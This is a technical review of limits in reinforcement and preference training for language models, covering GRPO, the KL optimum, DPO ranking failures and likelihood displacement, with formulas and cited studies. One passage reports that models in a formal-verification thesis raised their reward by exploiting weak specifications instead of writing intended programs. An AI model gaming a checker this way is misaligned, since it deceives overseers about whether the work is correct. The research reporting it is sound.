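Much current training with verifiable rewards uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm gives each one an advantage, a measure of how much better it did than the rest of its group. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write it as

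advantage of response i = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable. Suppose one response in a group of eight is right and earns 1. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33, so the right response has an advantage of about 2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the reward does nothing to the weights. The same happens if all eight are right. A penalty for departing from the reference model can still move the weights, but only back towards that model.

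If each response succeeds with probability p, all eight fail with probability (1 − p)⁸, which is 92% at p = 0.01 and 99% at p = 0.001. At p = 0.001, only about one group in 125 contains a success. Other algorithms have the same problem. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a prompt with no correct response gives no gradient under GRPO, the common alternatives REINFORCE and RLOO, or the paper's own new method.

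Dividing by the standard deviation does help when a group contains a success. For rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so in large groups the division changes the average gradient from p(1 − p) to √(p(1 − p)). The gradient at p = 0.001 is then only 16 times smaller than at p = 0.5. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) uses this formula to explain why training stalls on problems a model nearly always solves. The formula is symmetric in p and 1 − p, so the same explanation applies to problems a model nearly always fails.

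Scoring failures as −1 instead of 0 changes nothing, because GRPO subtracts the mean reward. Zhu and colleagues instead give different failed responses different advantages. They noticed that when the model failed on prompts it later solved, it tended to be more uncertain in the opening tokens. They therefore penalise failures with uncertain openings more heavily, on the theory that the policy is easier to redirect where it is uncertain. They report that this raised pass@256 on AIME 2024 by 10.0 points, or three of its 30 problems.

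### What the penalised objective favours

The penalty for leaving the reference model might seem to be what holds back a rare behaviour. To see how far it does, compare the policy that training reaches with the one that would maximise the penalised objective exactly. For one prompt, the objective is the sum over all responses y of

π(y) · [ r(y) − β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot raise the total. This requires the expression in square brackets to have the same value for every response. Solving for π gives the ideal policy:

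π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one behaviour gets Δ more reward than everything else the policy might do, its ideal odds are its reference odds multiplied by exp(Δ/β).

Suppose the reference model shows the behaviour once in a million responses and Δ is 1. At β = 0.1 the multiplier is exp(10), about 22,000, so the ideal policy shows the behaviour about 2% of the time. Lowering β to 0.05 raises the multiplier to exp(20), about 485 million, and the rate to more than 99%. The rate reaches 50% at β = 0.072, where the penalty for always showing the behaviour, 13.8β, equals the gain of 1. A response with a reference probability of exactly zero would stay at zero for any reward and any positive β, but softmax never produces an exact zero.

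The formula gives the best policy but not a way to find it. At β = 0.05 the objective overwhelmingly favours the rare behaviour, yet the starting policy would have to write a million responses, on average, to produce it once. Training starts at the reference model, where the gradient of the penalty is zero, and in the one-score policy the gradient of the reward is about one millionth. The objective is therefore almost flat at the starting point, even though the maximum is far away. Lowering β moves the maximum further towards the rare behaviour but does not make that behaviour appear in the samples. The formula also assumes that the network can represent any distribution over responses, but a real network may only be able to approximate the best one.

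### Vanishing gradients in reinforcement fine-tuning

Two years before their work on reward models as teachers, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a version of this limit for real networks. For any one prompt,

size of the gradient ≤ 6 · L · γ · s^(2/3)

L is the length of the response in tokens, γ measures how sensitive the token scores are to the weights, and s is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's own responses. The bound holds whether the average reward is high or low. A small s guarantees a small gradient, but the gradient can also be small when s is large. They proved a similar result for PPO, an algorithm common in RLHF. Optimisers that rescale the gradient don't remove the problem, because they rescale the combined gradient of the whole batch, and prompts with almost no spread in reward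 still contribute almost nothing to that gradient.

Razin and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2 and T5-base, two small early language models, on seven text-generation datasets. In three of the datasets, many prompts had a low average reward with almost no spread. In one of these, NarrativeQA, the pretrained model often continued the passage it was given instead of answering the question about it, so nearly all its responses scored badly. Reinforcement training changed the reward least on prompts with little initial spread. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between initial spread and change in reward was 0.48 for reinforcement training and 0.05 for supervised training on correct answers.

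Poor sampling could have caused this, so the researchers also built classification tasks with few enough possible answers to calculate the expected gradient exactly. They trained networks to spread their probability over several labels for each example, then, for some examples, rewarded only a label outside that set. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement training could not reach a high reward on these examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training quickly reached the maximum. More samples per update would not have helped much, since they only improve the estimate of a very small gradient. For a simplified linear model, the researchers proved that the time needed grows at least as fast as 1/s² with rewards, but no faster than log(1/s) with supervised training. In the one-score policy, s² is p(1 − p), so the times in the table follow the same pattern.

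Starting with supervised training largely solved the problem on NarrativeQA. Reinforcement training alone reached an average training reward of 0.101, compared with 0.537 when supervised training came first. None of the higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures or bonuses for varied output tested raised the reward from reinforcement training alone above 0.101. A shorter supervised phase, with 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the usual steps, still led to 96% of the final reward reached with the full phase. These models are small by current standards, and the rewards did not come from human feedback. Supervised training also requires somebody to write correct answers, which developers sometimes can't do.

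### Low starting points that stalled, and some that did not

In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Q, a terse programming language for financial databases. The model had some pre-training on Q but solved none of the test problems. It solved 5.0% after GRPO alone, and 26.3% when some of the training prompts also included solved examples. The reward did change the model trained without examples, because it gave partial credit for each unit test passed. The share of that model's programs that were valid Q rose from 3.1% to 89.1%. It mostly learned to write programs that run, which is much easier than writing correct ones.

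In *Wan-R1*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a more complete stall in a model that generates videos of a path through a maze. After GRPO alone, the base model produced no exactly correct paths. A version with supervised training got 33.3% of regular mazes right, and GRPO raised that to 61.1%. Video models differ from language models in many ways, but GRPO uses the same group comparison in both.

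A model that starts with a low success rate can still improve. Agashe and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general model with 3 billion parameters, on two tasks where its initial success rate was 1.33% on each. After 500 steps of plain GRPO, it sorted 53.33% of word lists correctly but completed only 6.00% of matrix manipulations. An average of 1.33% can mean a small chance of success on every problem or a good chance on a few easy ones. The matrix problems involved one to ten operations, so the early successes may have come mainly from the shortest problems and taught the model little about the longer ones.

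Models can also learn the wrong thing from early successes. In the master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), models had to write programs that an automatic verifier could prove correct. The verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models were exploiting weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. Once Tan filtered out the vulnerable tasks and let models revise their work after feedback, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

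A reward may stay at zero because the model never finds a correct answer or because the checker misreads every answer. In the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) advises checking the code that extracts the answer, how the reward varies within groups, and how it treats format.

If the reward works but no response passes every test, partial credit can restore some differences in reward between responses in a group. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), rewarding the share of tests passed soon stopped helping when used alone, and fewer than 0.01% of programs passed all their tests. As a warm-up, however, it produced enough complete successes for training to switch to the stricter all-or-nothing reward.

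### Counting the groups that succeed

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how rare a behaviour can be before training misses it. They trained small language models from scratch on nine million text puzzles, which let them control how often the models had seen the right action. In a typical puzzle, a key usually opens a chest but sometimes fails by chance. In a few games, the lock has changed and only the other tool, such as a hammer, works. After a reliable key fails twice, the hammer is more likely to work.

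When the switch to the hammer appeared in one of 23 such decisions in the training games, 9 of 10 reinforcement runs with small groups learned it. When it appeared in one of 232 or less often, none of 90 runs learned it. In those runs, the key still won most games, so training kept reinforcing it and reduced the small probability that the models gave the hammer by between a quarter and a half.

The expected number of groups with at least one winning switch best predicted whether a run would learn to switch. This number is the sum of each group's chance of containing a winning switch, given by the pass@k formula with the group size as k. Runs with about 35 expected groups had an even chance of learning, while those with 10 had one chance in ten and those with 80 had nine in ten. The total number of attempts was a worse predictor, because a second success in the same group adds little. With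 102,400 attempts in groups of 4 or 16, 9 of 10 runs learned to switch, but with the same number in groups of 256, only one did.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then used four to eight times the original budget to train on the switch that no run had learned at one in 232. This time 15 of 20 runs learned it, very close to the 15.1 predicted from the count, so the obstacle had been the original budget. By the same count, a behaviour with a success rate of 0.001 needs about 4,400 groups of eight to produce 35 successful groups, and a one-in-a-million behaviour needs about 4.4 million. The figure of 35 is specific to their game and training recipe, and a lower learning rate doubled or tripled it. Their largest model had 85 million parameters, so the exact threshold probably won't carry over to large language models.

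### Progress without direct reward

The one-score policy omits something important, which is that training on one prompt also changes a language model's responses to others, including prompts where it has never succeeded. This is the main reply to the claim that rewards cannot teach what a policy never does. If training on other prompts moves the weights by a small step η in direction g, the probability of the right response b to a hard prompt x changes by approximately

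change in log π(b | x) ≈ η · g · ∇log π(b | x)

The last two terms form a dot product, which is positive when the change that helps on the other prompts also helps on the hard one. The formula gives the change in log probability, so each step multiplies the probability by a factor that can be far from 1 even when the probability is tiny. Steps that add up to 6.9 would raise a response's probability from one in a million to about one in a thousand, where direct rewards could begin to have an effect.

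In one run of the puzzle experiment, the policy never tried the alternative tool on one of the nine rules under test, yet its probability of switching tools on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. Across 210 runs, the policy learned to switch tools on all nine rules in 53, on none in 138, and on some in 19. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues conclude that the reward had reinforced a general skill of changing tools after repeated failure. The skill still had to succeed on some rules before it could spread to the rest.

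Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found similar transfer in a pretrained language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The task was to find a path in a star-shaped graph with ten branches, each ten nodes long. Four reinforcement learning methods never produced a correct answer, although three of them had features meant to help when success is rare. One method scores each reasoning step by how often the answer turns out right from that point, so every step scored zero. But a model trained only on graphs with five branches, each five nodes long, solved about 65% of the ten-branch graphs.

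Some easier tasks did not help. When Prakash and Buvanesh mixed the large graphs with graphs that had only two branches, the model learned to explore two branches and then answer. When the easier graphs had branches only two nodes long, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections. Both strategies earned rewards on the easier graphs but failed on the large ones.

Evidence from ordinary mathematics and programming problems is harder to interpret. *PRISM* (2026) tracked programming prompts that an 8-billion-parameter model had failed in all 16 initial attempts, and found that the pass rate rose steadily during reinforcement training. But a model that fails 16 times on a prompt could still have a success rate as high as 17% (at 95% confidence), so direct rewards for occasional successes could explain much of the improvement.

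Zhu and colleagues tested a model 64 times on each of a set of problems outside its training set. In one continuation of training, the model solved an average of 12 of the 134 Math-Beyond problems it had previously failed, and failed 5.3 it had previously solved. The model had received no rewards on these problems, so the difference suggests some transfer. On AIME 2025, however, the gains and losses were nearly equal, as chance alone would produce. Even with 64 attempts, a problem the model rarely solves can switch between solved and unsolved by luck.

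Training on other prompts can also slow learning on a hard problem. *POPE* (2026) compared training on a hard problem alone with training on it alongside an easy one. A closely related easy problem slightly sped up learning on the hard problem, while an unrelated one made it much slower. The base model had similar success rates on the two easy problems, so their difficulty does not explain the difference.

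## Does preference training correct a ranking the model has wrong?

Preference pairs include a better response that training can use even if the policy would never have written it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on such pairs, but its loss depends only on how much the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities has changed since training began. The loss can therefore fall while the rejected response remains more probable than the preferred one, or while both responses become less probable.

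### Two log-ratios

DPO begins with the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty. Solving it for the reward gives β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of a reward model's score, and the shared term cancels. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss is

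loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y_w) / π(y_l) ) + log( π_ref(y_l) / π_ref(y_w) ) ] )

Training changes only the policy's log-ratio, log(π(y_w) / π(y_l)), which is positive when the policy ranks the pair correctly. The reference model's log-ratio, c, is fixed. It has the rejected response in the numerator, so it is positive when the reference model gives that response the higher probability.

At c = 10, the rejected response is about 22,000 times as probable as the preferred one. A difference in length alone can produce a gap this large. Twenty extra tokens with a typical probability of 0.6 each lower a response's log-probability by about 10, and judges tend to prefer longer responses.

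Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so the two log-ratios cancel and the loss is log 2, or 0.693, for every pair, whether or not the model ranks it correctly. If the reference model ranks one pair correctly by 10 and another wrongly by 10, and training raises the policy's log-ratio by 5 on each, both losses fall to 0.474. The policy then ranks the first pair correctly by 15 but still ranks the second wrongly by 5.

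### How few rankings flipped

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a policy gives the preferred response the higher probability. Most of the preference-tuned models it tested, open models such as Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, scored below 60% on common preference datasets. On AlpacaFarm, one of these datasets, four tuned models scored between 40% and 42%. Adjusting for response length raised their scores to 53% or 54%, still close to the 50% that guessing would give.

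These scores alone don't show that training failed, since a model may never have trained on the dataset used to test it. For UltraFeedback, a dataset with four responses to each prompt, Chen and colleagues also counted a ranking as correct only if all four were in the right order. A random ranking would be correct about 4% of the time.

Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's dataset of human choices between assistant replies, and tracked the rankings of 1,000 training pairs. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, when the loss on new pairs was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs it initially ranked wrong, and a few correct rankings had become wrong. The training loss had fallen steadily by then, mostly because the margin had grown on pairs the model already ranked correctly.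 Ranking accuracy rose substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

### How far the loss has to fall

Chen and colleagues explain the result with a short theorem. A ranking becomes correct when the policy's log-ratio reaches zero, and at that point only βc is left inside the sigmoid. The policy therefore ranks a pair correctly exactly when

loss ≤ −log σ(βc)

The same formula determines how strongly a pair affects the policy during training. The slope of the loss with respect to the policy's log-ratio has size β/2 at the start and shrinks as the pair's loss falls. The table gives both quantities for β = 0.1.

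| Reference model's error, c | Loss at which the ranking flips | Push at that point, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.644 | 95% |
| 10 | 0.313 | 54% |
| 20 | 0.127 | 24% |
| 50 | 0.007 | 1.3% |

So a pair with c = 50 gets almost no further push by the time it is about to flip. Lowering β to 0.01 still leaves the policy's log-ratio with 50 to move, even though the required loss rises from 0.007 to 0.474 and looks much easier to reach.

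Since c depends only on the reference model, developers can calculate it before training to find the pairs that DPO is unlikely to correct. Chen and colleagues found that the easy pairs were substantially shorter than the hard ones and generally had less ambiguous labels. Some wrong rankings may therefore involve doubtful labels.

The usual check on DPO training, "reward accuracy", can hide rankings that are still wrong. It counts a pair as correct if the expression inside the sigmoid is positive, which means only that the policy's log-ratio has risen since the start of training. A pair that starts out wrong by c = 10 passes after moving by 1, although it is still wrong by 9. Reward accuracy can therefore approach 100% while few rankings change.

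### Wrong rankings at the optimum

Even perfect training would leave some pairs in the wrong order. Suppose that a share α of all raters prefers y_w, and that training has access to this true share. Chen and colleagues show that the ideal policy then satisfies

π*(y_w) / π*(y_l) = [ π_ref(y_w) / π_ref(y_l) ] · ( α / (1 − α) )^(1/β)

Taking logarithms shows that the ideal policy ranks the pair correctly only if c is smaller than log(α / (1 − α)) / β. When 80% of raters agree (α = 0.8) and β = 0.1, this limit is log 4 / 0.1, or about 13.9. A pair with c = 10 would end up ranked correctly by a margin of 3.9, while a pair with c = 20 would remain ranked wrongly by 6.1, and further training would not correct it. The limit is about 4.1 when 60% of raters agree and 46 when 99% do. Lowering β to 0.01 makes each of these limits ten times higher.

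If raters are unanimous, the loss sets no limit on the gap between the two responses. Most preference datasets record only one rater's choice for each pair. The loss treats that choice as unanimous, so it can always fall further if the gap grows. Chen and colleagues point out that one choice is not evidence of unanimity, and that a proper estimate of α, the share of raters who prefer the chosen response, requires more raters.

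The limit explains at most part of the low accuracy they measured. For Zephyr 7B DPO on AlpacaFarm, they calculated an ideal accuracy of 90% to 100%, depending on β, but measured 42%. For Gemma 7B IT, the ideal was 67% to 100%, and they measured 40%.

### Is a wrong ranking a bad model?

A good objection to all this is that users read what a model writes and never ask it to rank two stored responses. The model may be unlikely to write either response in a pair, and a long, careful answer can have a lower probability than a short, poor one simply because it has more tokens. A model could also learn to classify preference pairs very well and still write badly. Chen and colleagues accept this, and say that they use ranking accuracy to study how the algorithms work and do not recommend it as a measure of quality.

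They also tested how ranking accuracy relates to win rate. At various points in DPO training, they used GPT-4 to judge how often Pythia 2.8B's responses to 500 training prompts were better than a baseline's. Early in training, the win rate and ranking accuracy rose together. As the weights moved further from the reference model's, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the loss on test pairs was still falling.

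In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues varied the reference model's influence by multiplying c in the loss by a factor γ between 0 and 2, where 1 is ordinary DPO. At γ = 0 and β = 0.1, a pair that the policy ranks wrongly by 10 starts with a loss of 1.313, and one that it ranks correctly by 10 starts at 0.313, so training now pushes harder on the wrong pair. Yet among the models that had moved far from their starting weights, higher ranking accuracy again went with a lower win rate. The researchers suspect that too much training on the margin damages the writing ability the model acquired in pre-training.

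A developer could therefore correct more rankings and get a worse assistant. But while the trained model is still close to the reference model, a ranking that stays wrong is a reason to doubt that the model has learned the correction.

### Preferred responses that lose probability

A correct ranking doesn't guarantee that the model will give the preferred response more often than it did before training. Suppose a policy gives each response in a pair a probability of 40%, and training lowers the preferred one to 10% and the rejected one to 0.1%. The preferred response is now 100 times as likely as the rejected one, and at β = 0.1 the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.489. But the total probability of all other responses has risen from 20% to 89.9%.

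Preference training can lower the loss while also lowering the average log-probability of the preferred responses, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They describe the displacement as benign if the probability goes to equally good responses, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

To see where the probability goes, they reduced the task to a one-token answer. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. After supervised training on the preferred tokens, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts. The table shows the average probability of the preferred token before DPO and at the point where it had fallen furthest.

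| Model | Preferred / rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes / No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | variants of "no" and of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No / Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
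| Llama 3 8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The largest fall, 0.96, was fairly harmless because the notable gains went to the same word, capitalized differently or with a space in front. The harmful cases were pairs with similar meanings, where training a model to say "No" instead of "Never", for example, could make it say "Yes".

The cause lies in how a model scores tokens. Each token's score is the dot product of its vector and a vector for the text so far. To widen the gap between the scores of "No" and "Never", training moves the text's vector in the direction of No's vector minus Never's. Suppose No is (−2, 1), Never is (−3, 0) and Yes is (3, 1). No minus Never is then (1, 1), and moving the text's vector by that amount changes the score of No by −1, of Never by −3 and of Yes by +4. The gap between No and Never grows by 2, as the loss requires.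 But if the model started with 85% on No, 10% on Never and 5% on Yes, No falls to 10% and Never to 0.2%, while Yes rises to 90%. No and Never both have negative first coordinates, and Never's is more negative, so moving the text's vector away from Never also moves it towards Yes.

Razin and colleagues proved that the preferred token's log-probability falls faster the more its vector aligns with the rejected token's vector, and the more the vectors of other likely tokens align with the difference between those two vectors. They note that earlier theories, including Ren and Sutherland's from 2024, covered simpler settings.

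For whole responses, Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, give a condition that uses gradients. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the weights. After one small step on a pair,

change in log π(y_w) is proportional to ‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l

The same kind of dot product lets training on an easy prompt help with a hard one. Here it works against the correction, because a step that lowers the probability of the rejected response also pushes down any preferred response that resembles it. If g_w · g_l exceeds ‖g_w‖², the preferred response loses probability overall. When Jian and colleagues trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, the probability of the preferred responses rose slowly at first and then declined, while that of the rejected ones fell throughout.

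Other pairs in the dataset can have the same effect. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) took a single training step on one pair, and the probability of the preferred response rose. When they took one step on a batch of pairs, the probability of many preferred responses fell. They attribute this partly to similarities in meaning between pairs, which cause the update for one pair to change the probabilities of responses in another.

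### What the model gives instead

Displaced probability can weaken the behaviour that training was meant to strengthen. Razin and colleagues trained Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct solely to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a refusal counted as better than compliance. Both models already refused most of the time, so for over 70% of the requests both responses were refusals, and a reward model picked the better one. Training the models away from the other refusal also made them less likely to refuse at all. After DPO, refusals on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Refusals fell similarly on held-out requests.

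Preference training can also make a model's most common mistake more likely. If training lowers the probability of both responses in a pair and changes nothing else, the freed probability goes to the remaining responses in proportion to what they already had. In the example of the pair at 40% each, if the other 20% were split between one response at 15% and another at 5%, those two would rise to about 67% and 22%. A mistake that is common in the model's output but missing from the rejected responses would gain the most.

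Jian and colleagues tested for this effect with the question "11 × 12 = ?". From 500 responses by the half-billion-parameter Qwen model, they took five correct ones as preferred and five incorrect ones as rejected, leaving the model's most probable response out of both sets. During DPO, the preferred responses became more probable and the rejected ones less probable, but the omitted response also became more probable. They argue that displaced probability goes mainly to whatever the model was most likely to say. One question is weak evidence for that, and the experiments with single tokens show that the probability can also go to a word with the opposite meaning, depending on how the tokens' vectors are arranged.

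### The model or the loss?

The single-token experiments rule out limited model capacity, which some earlier researchers had blamed, as a general explanation for displacement. Before DPO, Llama 3 8B gave "Yes" a probability of 0.99, so its weights could already represent the preferred behaviour, and there was only one prompt to learn. Training moved the model away from that behaviour. Jian and colleagues saw a similar loss on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The small Qwen model solved 36.3% of them originally, 44.3% after supervised training and 35.4% after DPO was added.

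Wrong rankings also seem to come mainly from the loss and from where training stops. The same networks ranked more of their training pairs correctly when DPO continued far beyond the point of overfitting, so there were weights that ranked those pairs correctly. However, reaching those weights through memorisation is not much use. A limit in the model is harder to rule out for pairs outside the training data. Low accuracy there could come from the loss, from labels that follow no consistent rule, or from distinctions the model cannot make, and Chen and colleagues' experiments do not separate these causes.

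### Choosing different pairs

If similar responses cause the trouble, one remedy is to leave them out. Razin and colleagues measure similarity with a score computed from the model's hidden embeddings, the vectors it produces for the text after each token. With S_w and S_l as the sums of these vectors over the preferred and the rejected response,

similarity score = S_w · S_l − ‖S_w‖²

They trained models on groups of 512 pairs chosen by this score. The probability of the preferred responses rose in the groups with low scores, and the higher the score, the more it fell. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement. In the refusal experiment, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates dropped again beyond that, so the filter has to discard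 most of the data to work.

Another proposal is to use on-policy pairs, whose responses are sampled from the model being trained. Kim and colleagues sampled several responses to each prompt from their starting model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and replaced the preferred response in UltraFeedback with the one a reward model scored highest. The resulting policy won 52.7% of comparisons with one trained on the original data. After a second round, with responses from the improved policy, it won 58.6%. These gains are modest, and win rates do not measure whether the preferred responses became more probable. The refusal experiment also used on-policy pairs, and its displacement was severe. Sampling from the model brings the data closer to what it would write, but can also produce two nearly identical responses.

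### Changing the loss

Adding ordinary supervised training on the preferred responses directly counters displacement. In the refusal experiment, this prevented the drop but raised refusals less than filtering did. Jian and colleagues combine supervised training with DPO and also penalise updates likely to raise the probability of the rejected response. Their method brought the small Qwen model to 49.3% on GSM8K, compared with 35.4% for supervised training followed by plain DPO. It brought a one-billion-parameter Llama model to 54.4%, compared with 49.6% for the same baseline. Part of the gain may come from continuing to train on correct solutions.

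*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the rejected response's term in the loss by a factor f slightly below 1. In ordinary DPO, the loss stays the same if both responses lose the same amount of log-probability. With f = 0.95, if both fall by 100, the expression in the square brackets falls by 5 and the loss rises. The preferred responses therefore keep more of their probability, but their margin over the rejected ones usually grows less.

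On preferred responses in UltraFeedback's test set, a Llama 3 8B model trained with f = 0.95 gave tokens a geometric mean probability of about 22%, compared with about 5% after ordinary DPO. The effect on quality is less clear. Yang and colleagues tried 16 settings, some of which changed f during training, and scored them on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations graded by GPT-4o. Seven settings beat DPO with Llama, and three did with Qwen 2 7B. Their method also beat DPO in direct comparisons when f was close to 1. However, they told the judge to consider how close each answer was to the dataset's reference answer, which favours a method designed to preserve such answers.

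Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace the problem to the KL penalty. The penalty depends on t · log t, where t is the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. This term is lowest at t = 0.37, which does no harm when the penalty covers all possible responses, because their probabilities must add up to one. But DPO's loss involves only the responses in the dataset. Pipano and colleagues prove that a penalty covering only those responses leads to exactly the same loss, and that under a mild condition, the optimum with this penalty gives each of them at most 37% of its reference-model probability.

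Their alternative, SquaredPO, uses (log t)² / 2, which is lowest at t = 1. In effect, β grows as a response loses probability, doubling when the probability halves. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared its summaries with those of the original model.

| Passes through the data | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
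| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

Among preferred summaries that lost probability in the first pass, 99.6% lost more in each of the next three with DPO, compared with only 4.2% with SquaredPO. SquaredPO still made preferred summaries less probable overall, but by much less than DPO did. The two methods scored almost the same on general benchmarks after one pass. SquaredPO avoided DPO's decline, but its best win rate was only one point above the 50% expected with no improvement. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings without tuning them for SquaredPO, so it might do better with tuning.

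## Can reinforcement learning teach what the base model could not do?

A preference pair supplies the better answer, even if training makes poor use of it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards only indicates whether an answer is correct, so the model itself has to produce every solution that training reinforces. This training has greatly improved language models at mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about what it changes. Some argue that it mostly makes the model produce more often the correct solutions it already produced occasionally. Others report solutions that the base model would not have found in any practical number of attempts.

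*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) calls these two outcomes elicitation and creation, and notes that neither is tied to a particular training method. Fine-tuning on good demonstrations can give a model behaviour it would never have produced on its own. Reinforcement learning with a strong penalty for leaving the reference model may only amplify behaviour the model already has.

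### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-known case for elicitation. They compared models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning with their base models, using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For mathematics, the main base models were Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5, from 7 to 32 billion parameters. The reinforcement learning used problems from GSM8K and MATH, two collections of school and competition mathematics, and rewarded only correct final answers.

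The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark once k, the number of attempts, reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a test of quantitative reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues also found that one model's pass@1 rose during training while its pass@256 fell.

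Training can raise a model's average success rate and still reduce the number of problems it solves when given many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of its attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 48%. But with 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model has only a 23% chance of solving the harder one. Average pass@256 therefore falls from nearly 100% to 61%. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the crossing curves to training that raises some success rates close to 100% and lets others fall.

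Comparisons at large k can mislead because faulty reasoning sometimes produces the right answer. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999. If an attempt with faulty reasoning has a 1% chance of producing the right one, 256 such attempts have a 92% chance of producing it at least once. A base model that varies its answers is more likely to be right by luck than a trained model that keeps repeating one mistake, so luck could explain some of the base models' advantage.

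Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, excluding one ambiguous case. Lucky guesses explain very little of the GSM8K result, but six problems are too few to show how much they contribute to the AIME curves. Programming provides better evidence than mathematics, because the base models also caught up there and a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests.

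Two further findings support the case for elicitation. The researchers measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions, and concluded that such solutions were already part of the base model's normal output. Models trained on a stronger model's written solutions often solved more problems than their base models, even at large k, so the networks were able to learn new reasoning that reinforcement learning did not teach them.

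Cai and colleagues ran plain GRPO as a baseline for their own method and found a similar average but wide variation. Across five models and three mathematics tests, plain GRPO changed pass@256 by −0.5 percentage points on average. It lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 18 points, but raised Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2025 by 24 points. The base model's advantage at large k is therefore common after this training but not universal.

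### Just beyond the problems a model has seen

Several studies from 2025 report that reinforcement learning extends what a model can solve. Cai and colleagues cite *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that longer, carefully controlled training expands the range of solvable problems. Wang, Li and colleagues cite *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan and colleagues, 2025) for the claim that models acquire new skills by composing old ones. If a model can already apply f and g, rewards can teach it to apply one to the result of the other.

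These results are hard to compare with Yue and colleagues' because nobody knows exactly what the pre-training data of a commercial-scale model contained. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this difficulty by training small models (100 million parameters each) from scratch on artificial word problems. A program generated each problem from a diagram of which quantities depend on which, so the researchers could set how many arithmetic operations it required.

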